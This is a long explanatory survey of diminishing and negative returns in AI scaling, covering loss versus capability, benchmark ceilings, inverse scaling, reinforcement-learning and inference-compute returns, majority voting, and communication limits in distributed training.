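In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much of recent progress isn't reflected in lower loss. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that uses a model's loss and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half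 of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) came without any change in loss. He is unsure whether the figure applies to the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

METR's own explanation, that models differ in how well they use extra tokens, comes from a research note of 5 December 2026 by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. They add that the balance between this skill and predicting single tokens has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before 2026 better prediction added 3 points a year to a capability index and better use of tokens added 12, and that in 2026 prediction added 10 and token use added 5. The trend in loss would break sharply, but the index would rise by 15 points a year throughout. As Techkoll points out, METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports and presents this one as a hypothesis.

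A finding in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is at least consistent with it. Three of the four capability measures it examined sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but the fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, did not. On WeirdML V2, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, so they have less chance to improve their results by using extra tokens. Epoch AI suggests these limits as one possible explanation.

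Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which have nothing to do with whether a model can complete a task. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve how a model uses its knowledge while hardly changing that average. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI has said that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower a model's loss, even though recent models rely heavily on such reasoning to solve hard problems.

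A trivial flaw can also give a model a very high loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. Loss on a fixed text is also a poor way to compare models trained on different data, since one model's data may have included more text of that kind. Patel and Han therefore scored their models on ten sets of test questions instead.

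Loss remains useful within one family of models. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But nobody can tell from a given loss which particular abilities a model will have. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, says that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

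### A wall made by the test

To measure ability directly, people usually use test scores, and a common argument for a limit to scaling starts from a score that is levelling off. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, makes this argument with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects. He plots the accuracy of well-known models against their training compute and concludes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only about one or two percentage points. He argues that scale alone will therefore not lead to artificial general intelligence, for which he uses a score of 90% as a stand-in.

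The one-or-two-point figure comes from the far end of an S-shaped curve that Shukla fitted to two models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Claude 4.1, not from tests of increasingly large models. The curve flattens near 95%. On it, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 10^25 operations, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 point beyond 10^27. Because an S-shaped curve always levels off, the method assumed a plateau, and the data could affect only where it occurred.

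They also fix its position poorly. Shukla puts the training compute of Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 operations. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 6.3 × 10^24, about six times as much. Using that figure and leaving Claude at 10^25 would shrink the gap between the two models from tenfold to less than twofold, and make the curve between them far steeper. Shukla also applies the exponent 0.34 from Chinchilla's law to compute, but there it describes the effect of model size. The exponent for compute, when model and text grow together, is about 0.15.

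A more careful fit would still have flattened, because no model can get more than 100% of the questions right. The ceiling is usually a little lower, since large tests contain some ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. A model that has reached 90% can gain at most ten more points, however much its ability improves.

The next table shows this with invented models. Each has ten times the compute of the one before and three times the odds of answering correctly, so odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, then 9 to 1. Each model's odds on the harder test are a hundredth of its odds on the easier one.

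| Compute | Easier test | Points gained | Harder test | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | | 1% | |
| 10 | 75% | 25 | 3% | 2 |
| 100 | 90% | 15 | 8% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 6 | 21% | 13 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 2 | 45% | 23 |

The models' scores appear to level off on the easier test and accelerate on the harder one, although the compute and the improvement in odds are the same on both. If the table continued, scores on the harder test would level off too, and showing further gains would require a still harder test.

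Counting wrong answers avoids part of the problem. On Shukla's curve, going from 90% to 95% correct takes 5.6 times the compute and halves the number of mistakes. Shukla presents this as a poor return for five points, but it would be a very good one by the standards of the scaling laws, under which halving the reducible loss takes 49 or 91 times the compute.

Still, the flattening is real for some purposes. A student who only wants help with questions like those on MMLU-Pro gains little from a model that scores 95% instead of 90%. Shukla's advice that businesses build on existing models rather than wait for better ones may be sound for that kind of work, but that doesn't mean the gains will be equally small for harder work.

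### Small errors and long tasks

The value of removing the last few mistakes depends heavily on how many steps a job has. This is Sinha and colleagues' main argument against reading too much into slow progress on short tests. The table applies their formula from earlier, in which the number of steps that gives an even chance of success is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
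|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

From the first row to the second, accuracy rises by half a percentage point and the length of the job doubles. At accuracies this high, the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, and cutting it to a tenth makes the job about ten times longer.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. In real models, errors depend on each other in several ways, and not all of them shorten the job a model can complete.

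- Mistakes can breed mistakes, as they did in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues. If accuracy is 99% for the first 35 steps and 98% after that, the length falls from 69 steps to 52.
- A model can notice and repair its mistakes. If it catches nine out of ten without doing any damage in the process, an error rate of 1% acts like one of 0.1%, and the length rises to 693.
- Errors can cluster in certain jobs. Imagine a model that fails every step in one job out of a hundred and no steps in the other ninety-nine. Its average accuracy per step is also 99%, yet it completes 99% of jobs of any length.
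- Steps differ in difficulty. If a job contains one step that the model cannot do at all, better accuracy on the others is worthless.

The last of these is the most serious problem for the optimistic reading. A model whose accuracy on routine steps rises from 99% to 99.9% will not necessarily finish projects ten times as long, because longer projects tend to include more unusual steps. The formula does show that small gains on a short test can matter a great deal, but researchers have to give models long tasks to find out how much they matter in practice.

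### When more training made models worse

So far the returns have been small or hard to measure, but positive. In some experiments, larger or longer-trained models did worse.

The best-known cases come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest held in 2022 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. In one, the model has to end the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish it with "fonder", because they had learned the proverb better. In another, the model reads about a bet and its outcome and has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. In the worked examples at the start of the prompt, good bets always won and bad bets always lost. Larger models were better at picking up patterns from examples,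 and here they learned to judge a bet by its outcome, which gave the wrong answer when a bad bet paid off.

In both tasks, the larger models failed because they had become better at remembering text or copying a pattern before they were good enough at following the instruction. Still larger models might therefore be expected to recover, and many did. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. Performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then rose again. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had also reversed the decline on the betting task.

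These reversals show that it is risky to extrapolate a downward trend, and the same is true of upward trends. McKenzie and colleagues also discuss tasks on which performance improved at first and then declined. The smooth average loss in a scaling law can hide gains or declines in particular abilities.

Pretraining a small model for a very long time can also make it perform worse after further training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. One had been pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both received the same training in following instructions, the version with more pretraining scored more than 2% worse on several standard tests, although it had been better before that training. The researchers call this "catastrophic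 overtraining".

They argue this happens because longer pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to change. When they added the same amount of random noise to models at different stages of pretraining, it did more harm to those that had trained for longer. Training after pretraining also changes the parameters, so it disturbs more of what these models have learned.

This is a true negative return, and it can't be detected from pretraining loss, which keeps falling. But it appeared at about 2,300 tokens per parameter, over a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of training compute. Using the additional compute on a larger model would have lowered the number of tokens per parameter, and a developer who wants the small model can stop training at 2.3 trillion tokens.

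## Returns to longer thinking and repeated attempts

Inference compute is the compute spent each time somebody uses a finished model. It can go into one long chain of reasoning, in which the model plans, tries something and corrects its mistakes before it answers. It can also go into many separate attempts at the same question, from which a person or program has to choose one answer. Neither method requires parts of a system to exchange messages, so any limit on the returns must come from something other than communication overhead.

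### How models learned to use long chains

Reinforcement learning made long chains of reasoning worth the extra compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which a model attempts each maths problem 16 times and a program checks the answers. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the program then subtracts the average from each score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the positive attempts more likely and those in the negative attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

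Models trained this way tend to write more, even if nobody asks them to. The answers of DeepSeek's R1 grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, as Toby Ord mentions in an online discussion of his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). According to the essay, the first reasoning models improved somewhat even when their answers stayed the same length, but much more of the improvement came from their new ability to make good use of reasoning chains about 30 times longer.

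### Equal gains for multiplied spending

Scores often rise roughly in line with the logarithm of inference compute. Ord's rule of thumb is that 100 times the compute takes a model from about 20% to 80% on a test such as AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, so each tenfold increase adds about 30 points. If a model scores 20% with 1,000 tokens, it would score 50% with 10,000 and 80% with 100,000. The first 30-point gain requires 9,000 extra tokens and the second requires 90,000.

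The rule doesn't hold everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far larger budgets than most published tests allow. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the larger one, and the last column converts each gain to a common scale.

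| Test | Tokens per run | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
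| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These figures are rough because the models differed a lot and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The team also scored generously, counting a run as successful if any answer submitted along the way was correct, so the measured curves could flatten but never fall.

Returns look better when measured by the length of the jobs a model can complete. *More compute, more capability*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen's team works, reports that a model needs thousands of tokens for a job that would take a skilled human a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. On cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the jobs that the leading models could complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours to about 14.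 Returns still diminished, since 20 times the compute gave 7 times the length, but much more mildly than the logarithmic rule implies.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Ord thinks the returns to adding compute to reinforcement learning are poor. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, each covering roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. The AIME score rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning compute, which is about half the slope. At that slower rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the training compute. A later chart for o3 fits this, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

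Each GPT generation took about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Ord estimated that matching one of these jumps through reinforcement learning would take a million times the reinforcement-learning compute. OpenAI could afford the early increases because it started from so little. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, as a chart from xAI suggested for its model Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Developers would then have to rely on longer chains of reasoning, which cost money every time the model is used. Ord concluded that developers may have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence", though he later said this was stronger than he had intended.

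Several commenters on the essay disagreed. One argued that reinforcement learning also raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, and doubted that Grok 4 without this training could match the finished model just by thinking 100 times longer. Ord agreed that the training makes longer chains of thought useful, but replied that running them still costs money.

Another commenter questioned Ord's explanation that a model learns little from a single right-or-wrong score at the end of a long answer. A constant inefficiency only shifts the line sideways on a logarithmic chart, without flattening it. Answers that get longer during training could flatten it. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. This would halve the slope. The commenter expected the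 returns to be poor, but less so than Ord had estimated, partly because developers would start spending more on better training problems.

They also disagreed about whether customers would pay. Ord doubted that someone who spends about a dollar a day on AI would ever spend a thousand. A commenter answered that models that can do longer jobs are worth more to their users. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* supports this reply. Inference bills rise partly because models take on work that would also have cost more if a human had done it, and that part of the increase doesn't make AI worse value.

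Ord was also writing a few months before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again, so developers had more options than he expected.

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning.
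- R0 is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

If B is 1, the model has made 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M, 91% at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M. The two tenfold steps between a tenth of M and ten times M add 41 percentage points each, so the curve looks nearly straight over that stretch. Ord took OpenAI's lines to be the middle of such a curve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that the slope is small near the start and near the ceiling, so the slope on one stretch does not reliably predict the slope on the next.

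The team fitted the formula to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. So these returns saturate, but only for a fixed model, method and set of problems. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger model in the same study needed a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match a model of 8 billion parameters.

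### Many attempts with a checker

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^k. The table applies this formula to four invented problems.

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
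| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes 63% after 100 attempts. The last column suggests one reason scores often follow the logarithm of compute. From 10 attempts onward, each tenfold increase gives a good chance of solving another problem and adds about 24 points to the average. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites repeated-sampling experiments that found this roughly logarithmic pattern, but says that no universal law for inference compute exists yet.

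All of this assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. In formal software verification, a computer can do this by checking a proof that the program meets its specification. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude models on this kind of work and found no sign of a plateau over several orders of magnitude of inference compute. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit further answers added 25 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't.

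A fixed budget can go to one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs of a tenth the length, and counted a problem as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average share of problems solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. The newest models generally gained the least. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs, presumably because the runs ended before the models could solve some of the problems.

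Reinforcement learning can also reduce the value of repeated attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training usually raised the chance of success on one attempt but lowered the chance that any of 1,024 attempts would succeed. The trained model used fewer different strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, so it could fail every attempt at a problem that needed one of the neglected strategies. BoxNet, a planning puzzle, was one of the exceptions. Success there rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

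### Voting without a checker

If nobody can check the answers, a common substitute is to take the most frequent one. This works when the right answer is also the most likely one. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where it isn't. When asked to judge a factual claim, GPT-3.5 chose the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. Taking the majority of a thousand answers would therefore almost certainly give the wrong verdict, which is worse than asking once.

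Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on several sets of questions rose and then fell as they added votes. They attributed this to the mix of easier and harder questions in each set. The next table illustrates this with an invented test that has two possible answers per question. The model is right 85% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 40% of the time on the harder half.

| Votes | Easier half | Harder half | Whole test | Whole test with a checker |
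|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 65% | 89% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 25% | 62% | 99.8% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 100% |

The first few votes raise the score because the easier questions improve faster than the harder ones get worse. After that, the easier questions have little left to gain and the losses on the harder ones outweigh their gains, so the return to compute becomes negative. Coordination costs can't be the reason, because the voters never communicate. Using a checker to select from the same answers gives a nearly perfect score.

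Later studies found that voting did the same harm to accuracy on individual questions, but often not to average accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because it improved greatly on a few questions. Bahuguna then tried using the models' confidence, or how often their answers agreed, to decide when to vote, but neither method did meaningfully better than always voting.

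*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on its main mathematics test, whether the same models ran with reasoning switched on or off. Two effects of reasoning roughly cancelled out. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical, which makes it harder for the right answer to win. But the models were also wrong less often, so the share of questions on which they got fewer than half of their attempts right shrank by a factor of 2.7.

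Voting across repeated samples can make even stronger models less accurate. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), repeated sampling lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 3.7%, and the model got 23% of the easy problems wrong after solving them with a single sample.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Accuracy can also fall when a single chain of reasoning gets too long. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit this effect and tested nine models on them: three Claude models, three OpenAI models and three open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1.

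In the simplest task, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange and is asked how many fruits they have. The team inserted irrelevant statistics or computer code between the description and the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but as it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with irrelevant statistics and to about 80% with irrelevant code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when there were five distractions. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less. The models tended to treat every detail in the prompt as relevant and tried to use all of them.

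Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this. In logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, the longest answers were often less accurate than the shortest, because the models kept testing new possibilities and reconsidering deductions they had already made.

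Part of this evidence is ambiguous. For some comparisons, the team asked each question five times, let the model choose how long to reason, and ranked the answers by length. A commenter in *Inverse scaling in test time compute* objected that an answer may be long because the model got stuck, in which case the length didn't cause the failure. R1's fall from 70% to 30% appeared only in this kind of comparison. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting task also appeared when the team told the model how much to reason, so the objection doesn't explain that result.

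The tasks were also chosen to produce failures. On ordinary arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with the leading models of late 2026, so it isn't clear how many of these particular failures remain. But McFadyen and colleagues saw some newer models reach a good answer on HealthBench and then replace it with a worse one. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reasoning models more generally, with accuracy rising at first and then falling as the output becomes repetitive. Developers can avoid much of this loss by stopping the model earlier, if they can tell when to stop it.

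### What decides the returns

Returns depend heavily on whether answers can be checked reliably. AISI found the strongest gains in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can run its code or test its attack and try again. Even a perfect checker can only choose among the answers it receives. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a majority vote over 16 answers was right on 78% of questions, and at least one of the 16 was right on 88%. Better selection could therefore have added up to ten percentage points, but the remaining 12% of questions needed new answers.

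Repeated attempts also help only on problems where each attempt has some chance of success, and an average score doesn't show how many problems those are. A model that scores 1% on a test may have a 1% chance on every problem, in which case 100 attempts with a checker raise its score to about 63%. Or it may always solve the same one problem in a hundred and never solve the others, in which case it will still score 1% after a million attempts. A longer attempt can sometimes help where more attempts can't, because it may raise the chance of success above zero. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so thirty attempts of a million tokens each would probably all have failed.

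Finally, the attempts have to fail in different ways. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for voters who share some of their mistakes. If any two votes have correlation c, n voters give a result about as stable as n/(1 + (n−1)c) independent voters would. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and adding more barely helps.

Different models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a checker that reliably picked out the correct answer would have scored 14 points higher than the majority vote without the models generating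 more answers.

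## Communication limits in computers and brains

Separate attempts at a question need no communication, but the chips in a training cluster have to exchange results constantly, and so do the neurons in a brain. Since the 1960s, computer engineers have studied how much this communication slows a system down. As a system gets more machines, its speed levels off, keeps rising or starts to fall, depending on which of the engineers' three best-known formulas applies.

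### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Nearly every job includes some steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Their share of the running time on one machine is the serial fraction, s. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra machines do nothing for this part. If a job takes one hour on one machine, then on N machines the serial part still takes s hours and the rest takes (1−s)/N hours, so

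speed-up = 1 / (s + (1−s)/N)

A 100-hour job with a serial fraction of 5% has 5 hours of work that can't be divided among machines. Ten machines finish the job in 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, a speed-up of 6.9. A hundred machines take 5.95 hours and a thousand take 5.1. No number of machines can finish in under 5 hours, so the speed-up never exceeds 20.

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people who get a larger machine usually give it a larger problem. Suppose a thousand machines still run for 100 hours, with 5 hours of serial work and 95 hours in which all of them are busy. One machine would need 5 + 95 × 1,000 = 95,005 hours for the same work, so the speed-up is about 950. Gustafson's formula for the speed-up is s + (1−s)N, where s is now the serial share of the running time on N machines.

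The two laws are consistent. In the larger problem, the serial part has shrunk from 5% of the work to about 0.005%, and Amdahl's formula with that fraction also gives a speedup of 950. The benefit of adding processors depends on whether the serial part grows with the problem. In AI training it does, though more slowly than the rest.

Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, adapts the law to AI hardware to work out how to divide a fixed budget between specialised and programmable circuits. Specialised circuits are R times as efficient but suit only work that no longer gains from more compute. The remaining share of the work, S, keeps producing better results with more compute, and Lu assigns it to programmable circuits. Specialised circuits are then worth buying only if R is greater than 1/(1−S). If R is 10 and S is 50%, it is best to spend a sixth of the budget on them, which cuts the running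 time by 20%. If R is still 10 but S is 90%, it is best to spend nothing on them. This result may be useful to chip designers, but it doesn't change Amdahl's serial limit.

### When extra machines slow the job down

In neither law can an extra machine do harm. The performance analyst Neil Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, describes a third formula, the Universal Scalability Law, in which it can:

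speed-up = N / (1 + s(N−1) + kN(N−1))

Here s measures the time machines lose waiting for a resource that only one can use at a time, and k measures the time they lose because each pair has to exchange data. If k is zero, the formula is the same as Amdahl's. Both losses are close to zero when many machines search through text, but substantial in an online reservation system, where every machine changes the same records and has to receive the others' changes.

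The table uses s = 0.05 and three values of k.

| Machines | k = 0 (Amdahl) | k = 0.0001 | k = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 | 19.2 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 | 16.6 |

With k = 0.0001, the speed-up peaks at 14.4 with about 97 machines. A thousand machines are slower than ten, and ten thousand are slower than one.

The pairwise term is the whole reason for the peak. Turning the formula upside down gives the running time as a share of the time on one machine:

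s + (1−s)/N + k(N−1)

The first part is constant. Adding one more machine cuts the second part by about (1−s)/N² and raises the third by k. These two amounts are equal when N is the square root of (1−s)/k, which is about 97 here. If k were zero, every extra machine would save a little time.

As Gunther explains, the formula reflects how the machines are connected only through the values of s and k. An engineer can therefore change these values by redesigning the connections. Cutting k to a hundredth of its value moves the peak from about 97 machines to about 975.

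A better method can sometimes eliminate the pairwise exchange. Suppose that a thousand chips each hold one number and all of them need the total. If every chip sends its number to every other, each receives 999 numbers. If they instead pass a running total around a ring, then pass the final total around again, each receives about two. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that the minimum for N chips is 2(N−1)/N numbers per chip, which stays below two however large the cluster becomes. Training relies heavily on sums of this kind. The ring adds delay, because about 2,000 messages have to be sent one after another. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, takes only about ten rounds, and sending the total back to every chip takes about ten more.

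Gunther's formula also describes a worst case in which all the machines need the shared resource at once. If they make their requests at different times, they lose less throughput.

### Dividing up a training run

Developers have four main ways to divide a training run among chips, and large runs combine them:

- Data parallelism. Each group of chips has a copy of the model and processes different text. The groups then average the corrections they want to make to the parameters.
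- Tensor parallelism. Several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and combine their partial results before the next layer starts. This needs the fastest connections.
- Pipeline parallelism. Different chips hold different layers and pass the results along like an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, different chips hold different blocks of parameters.

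Like an assembly line, a pipeline has idle stages while it fills and empties. With P stages and m pieces of work, a simple pipeline is idle for (P−1)/(P−1+m) of the time. Eight stages are idle 88% of the time with one piece of work, but only 11% with 56 pieces. Newer schedules remove nearly all of this idle time by postponing work that can wait and doing it in the gaps.

Data parallelism is the easiest to extend, but it runs into a limit on batch size, the amount of text a model processes between one update of its parameters and the next. The text in a batch gives an estimate of how to change the parameters. A larger batch makes the estimate more precise, but after a while the extra precision hardly helps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation:

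progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + n/b)

Here b is the batch size and n is the critical batch size, beyond which returns fall quickly. A batch a tenth of the critical size gives 9% of the maximum progress, a batch of the critical size gives 50%, and a batch ten times the critical size gives 91%. The first tenfold increase multiplies progress by 5.5 and the second by only 1.8. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) therefore warns that training with the largest batch the hardware can handle may be a mistake.

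Each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so updates are a serial part of training. *Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of training text, and cites an earlier estimate of 0.47 for the exponent. With that exponent, ten times the text allows a batch about three times as large, but the run still needs about 3.4 times as many updates. Gustafson's reply therefore holds only partly, because the serial part of training also grows with the problem.

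### Measured losses

In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on up to 2,048 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They gave each chip the same amount of work at every cluster size. Up to about 128 chips, nearly all the communication could happen while the chips were computing. Beyond that, chips had to wait for data. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, the work each chip did in a given time fell by 37%, while the power it used fell by only 6%. Sixteen times as many chips therefore did about ten times as much work in the same time.

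The losses were larger when the batch size stayed fixed as chips were added, which left each chip with less to do. Going from 16 chips to 256 lowered utilisation (the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic rate used for training) from 40% to less than 15%, so sixteen times the hardware gave less than six times the speed.

Part of the 37% loss came from how the team had divided the work. Adding tensor parallelism in the 2,048-chip cluster raised the speed by 53%, which would recover nearly all of the loss if the two runs are comparable.

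Faster chips can also lower utilisation. The H100 does more than three times as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's earlier A100, but the connections between chips in the same server are only 50% faster. Fernandez and colleagues measured utilisation of 60% on the A100 and 41% on the H100, though the H100 still did about twice as much useful work per second.

### How far the limit is

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a theoretical model of the largest possible cluster because nobody can afford to test one. They assumed a three-month limit on training runs, H100 chips and the parallel training methods of 2024. In the model, utilisation starts to fall substantially at about 2 × 10^28 operations, and no cluster of any size can complete a run of more than about 2 × 10^31 operations.

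The second limit is Amdahl's law applied to training. It follows from a few steps:

1. A model with 100 blocks of layers has to do about 400 matrix multiplications in sequence for each update.
2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, however many chips share it, because chips need time to start work and exchange results. An update therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such updates.
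4. At 4 million tokens per update, the model can train on about 8.6 quadrillion tokens.
5. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model can have about 430 trillion parameters.
6. Six operations per parameter per token gives about 2 × 10^31 operations.

More chips would not help, because none of these steps depends on the number of chips. Halving the delay would allow both twice the text and twice the parameters, and so four times the compute. Larger batches and models with fewer, wider layers would help in the same way.

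The result is sensitive to how fast critical batch size is assumed to grow with compute. In the baseline, it grows as the 1/6 power of compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek had found a power of about 0.33, and with that value utilisation stays high until about 3 × 10^33 operations. The estimate cited in *Power Lines* falls between these two powers if model size and the amount of training text grow together.

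Utilisation drops in training runs about a hundred times larger than the largest one up to 2024. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected developers to reach that size in about three years, and the absolute limit in about seven, if training compute kept growing at its recent rate. But they calculated that a run of 10^30 operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. Developers are likely to run out of money before signal delay makes a larger run impossible.

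### Larger clusters and distant sites

Meta has since trained on many more chips than Fernandez and colleagues used. According to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. The paper reports high utilisation but doesn't give a figure.

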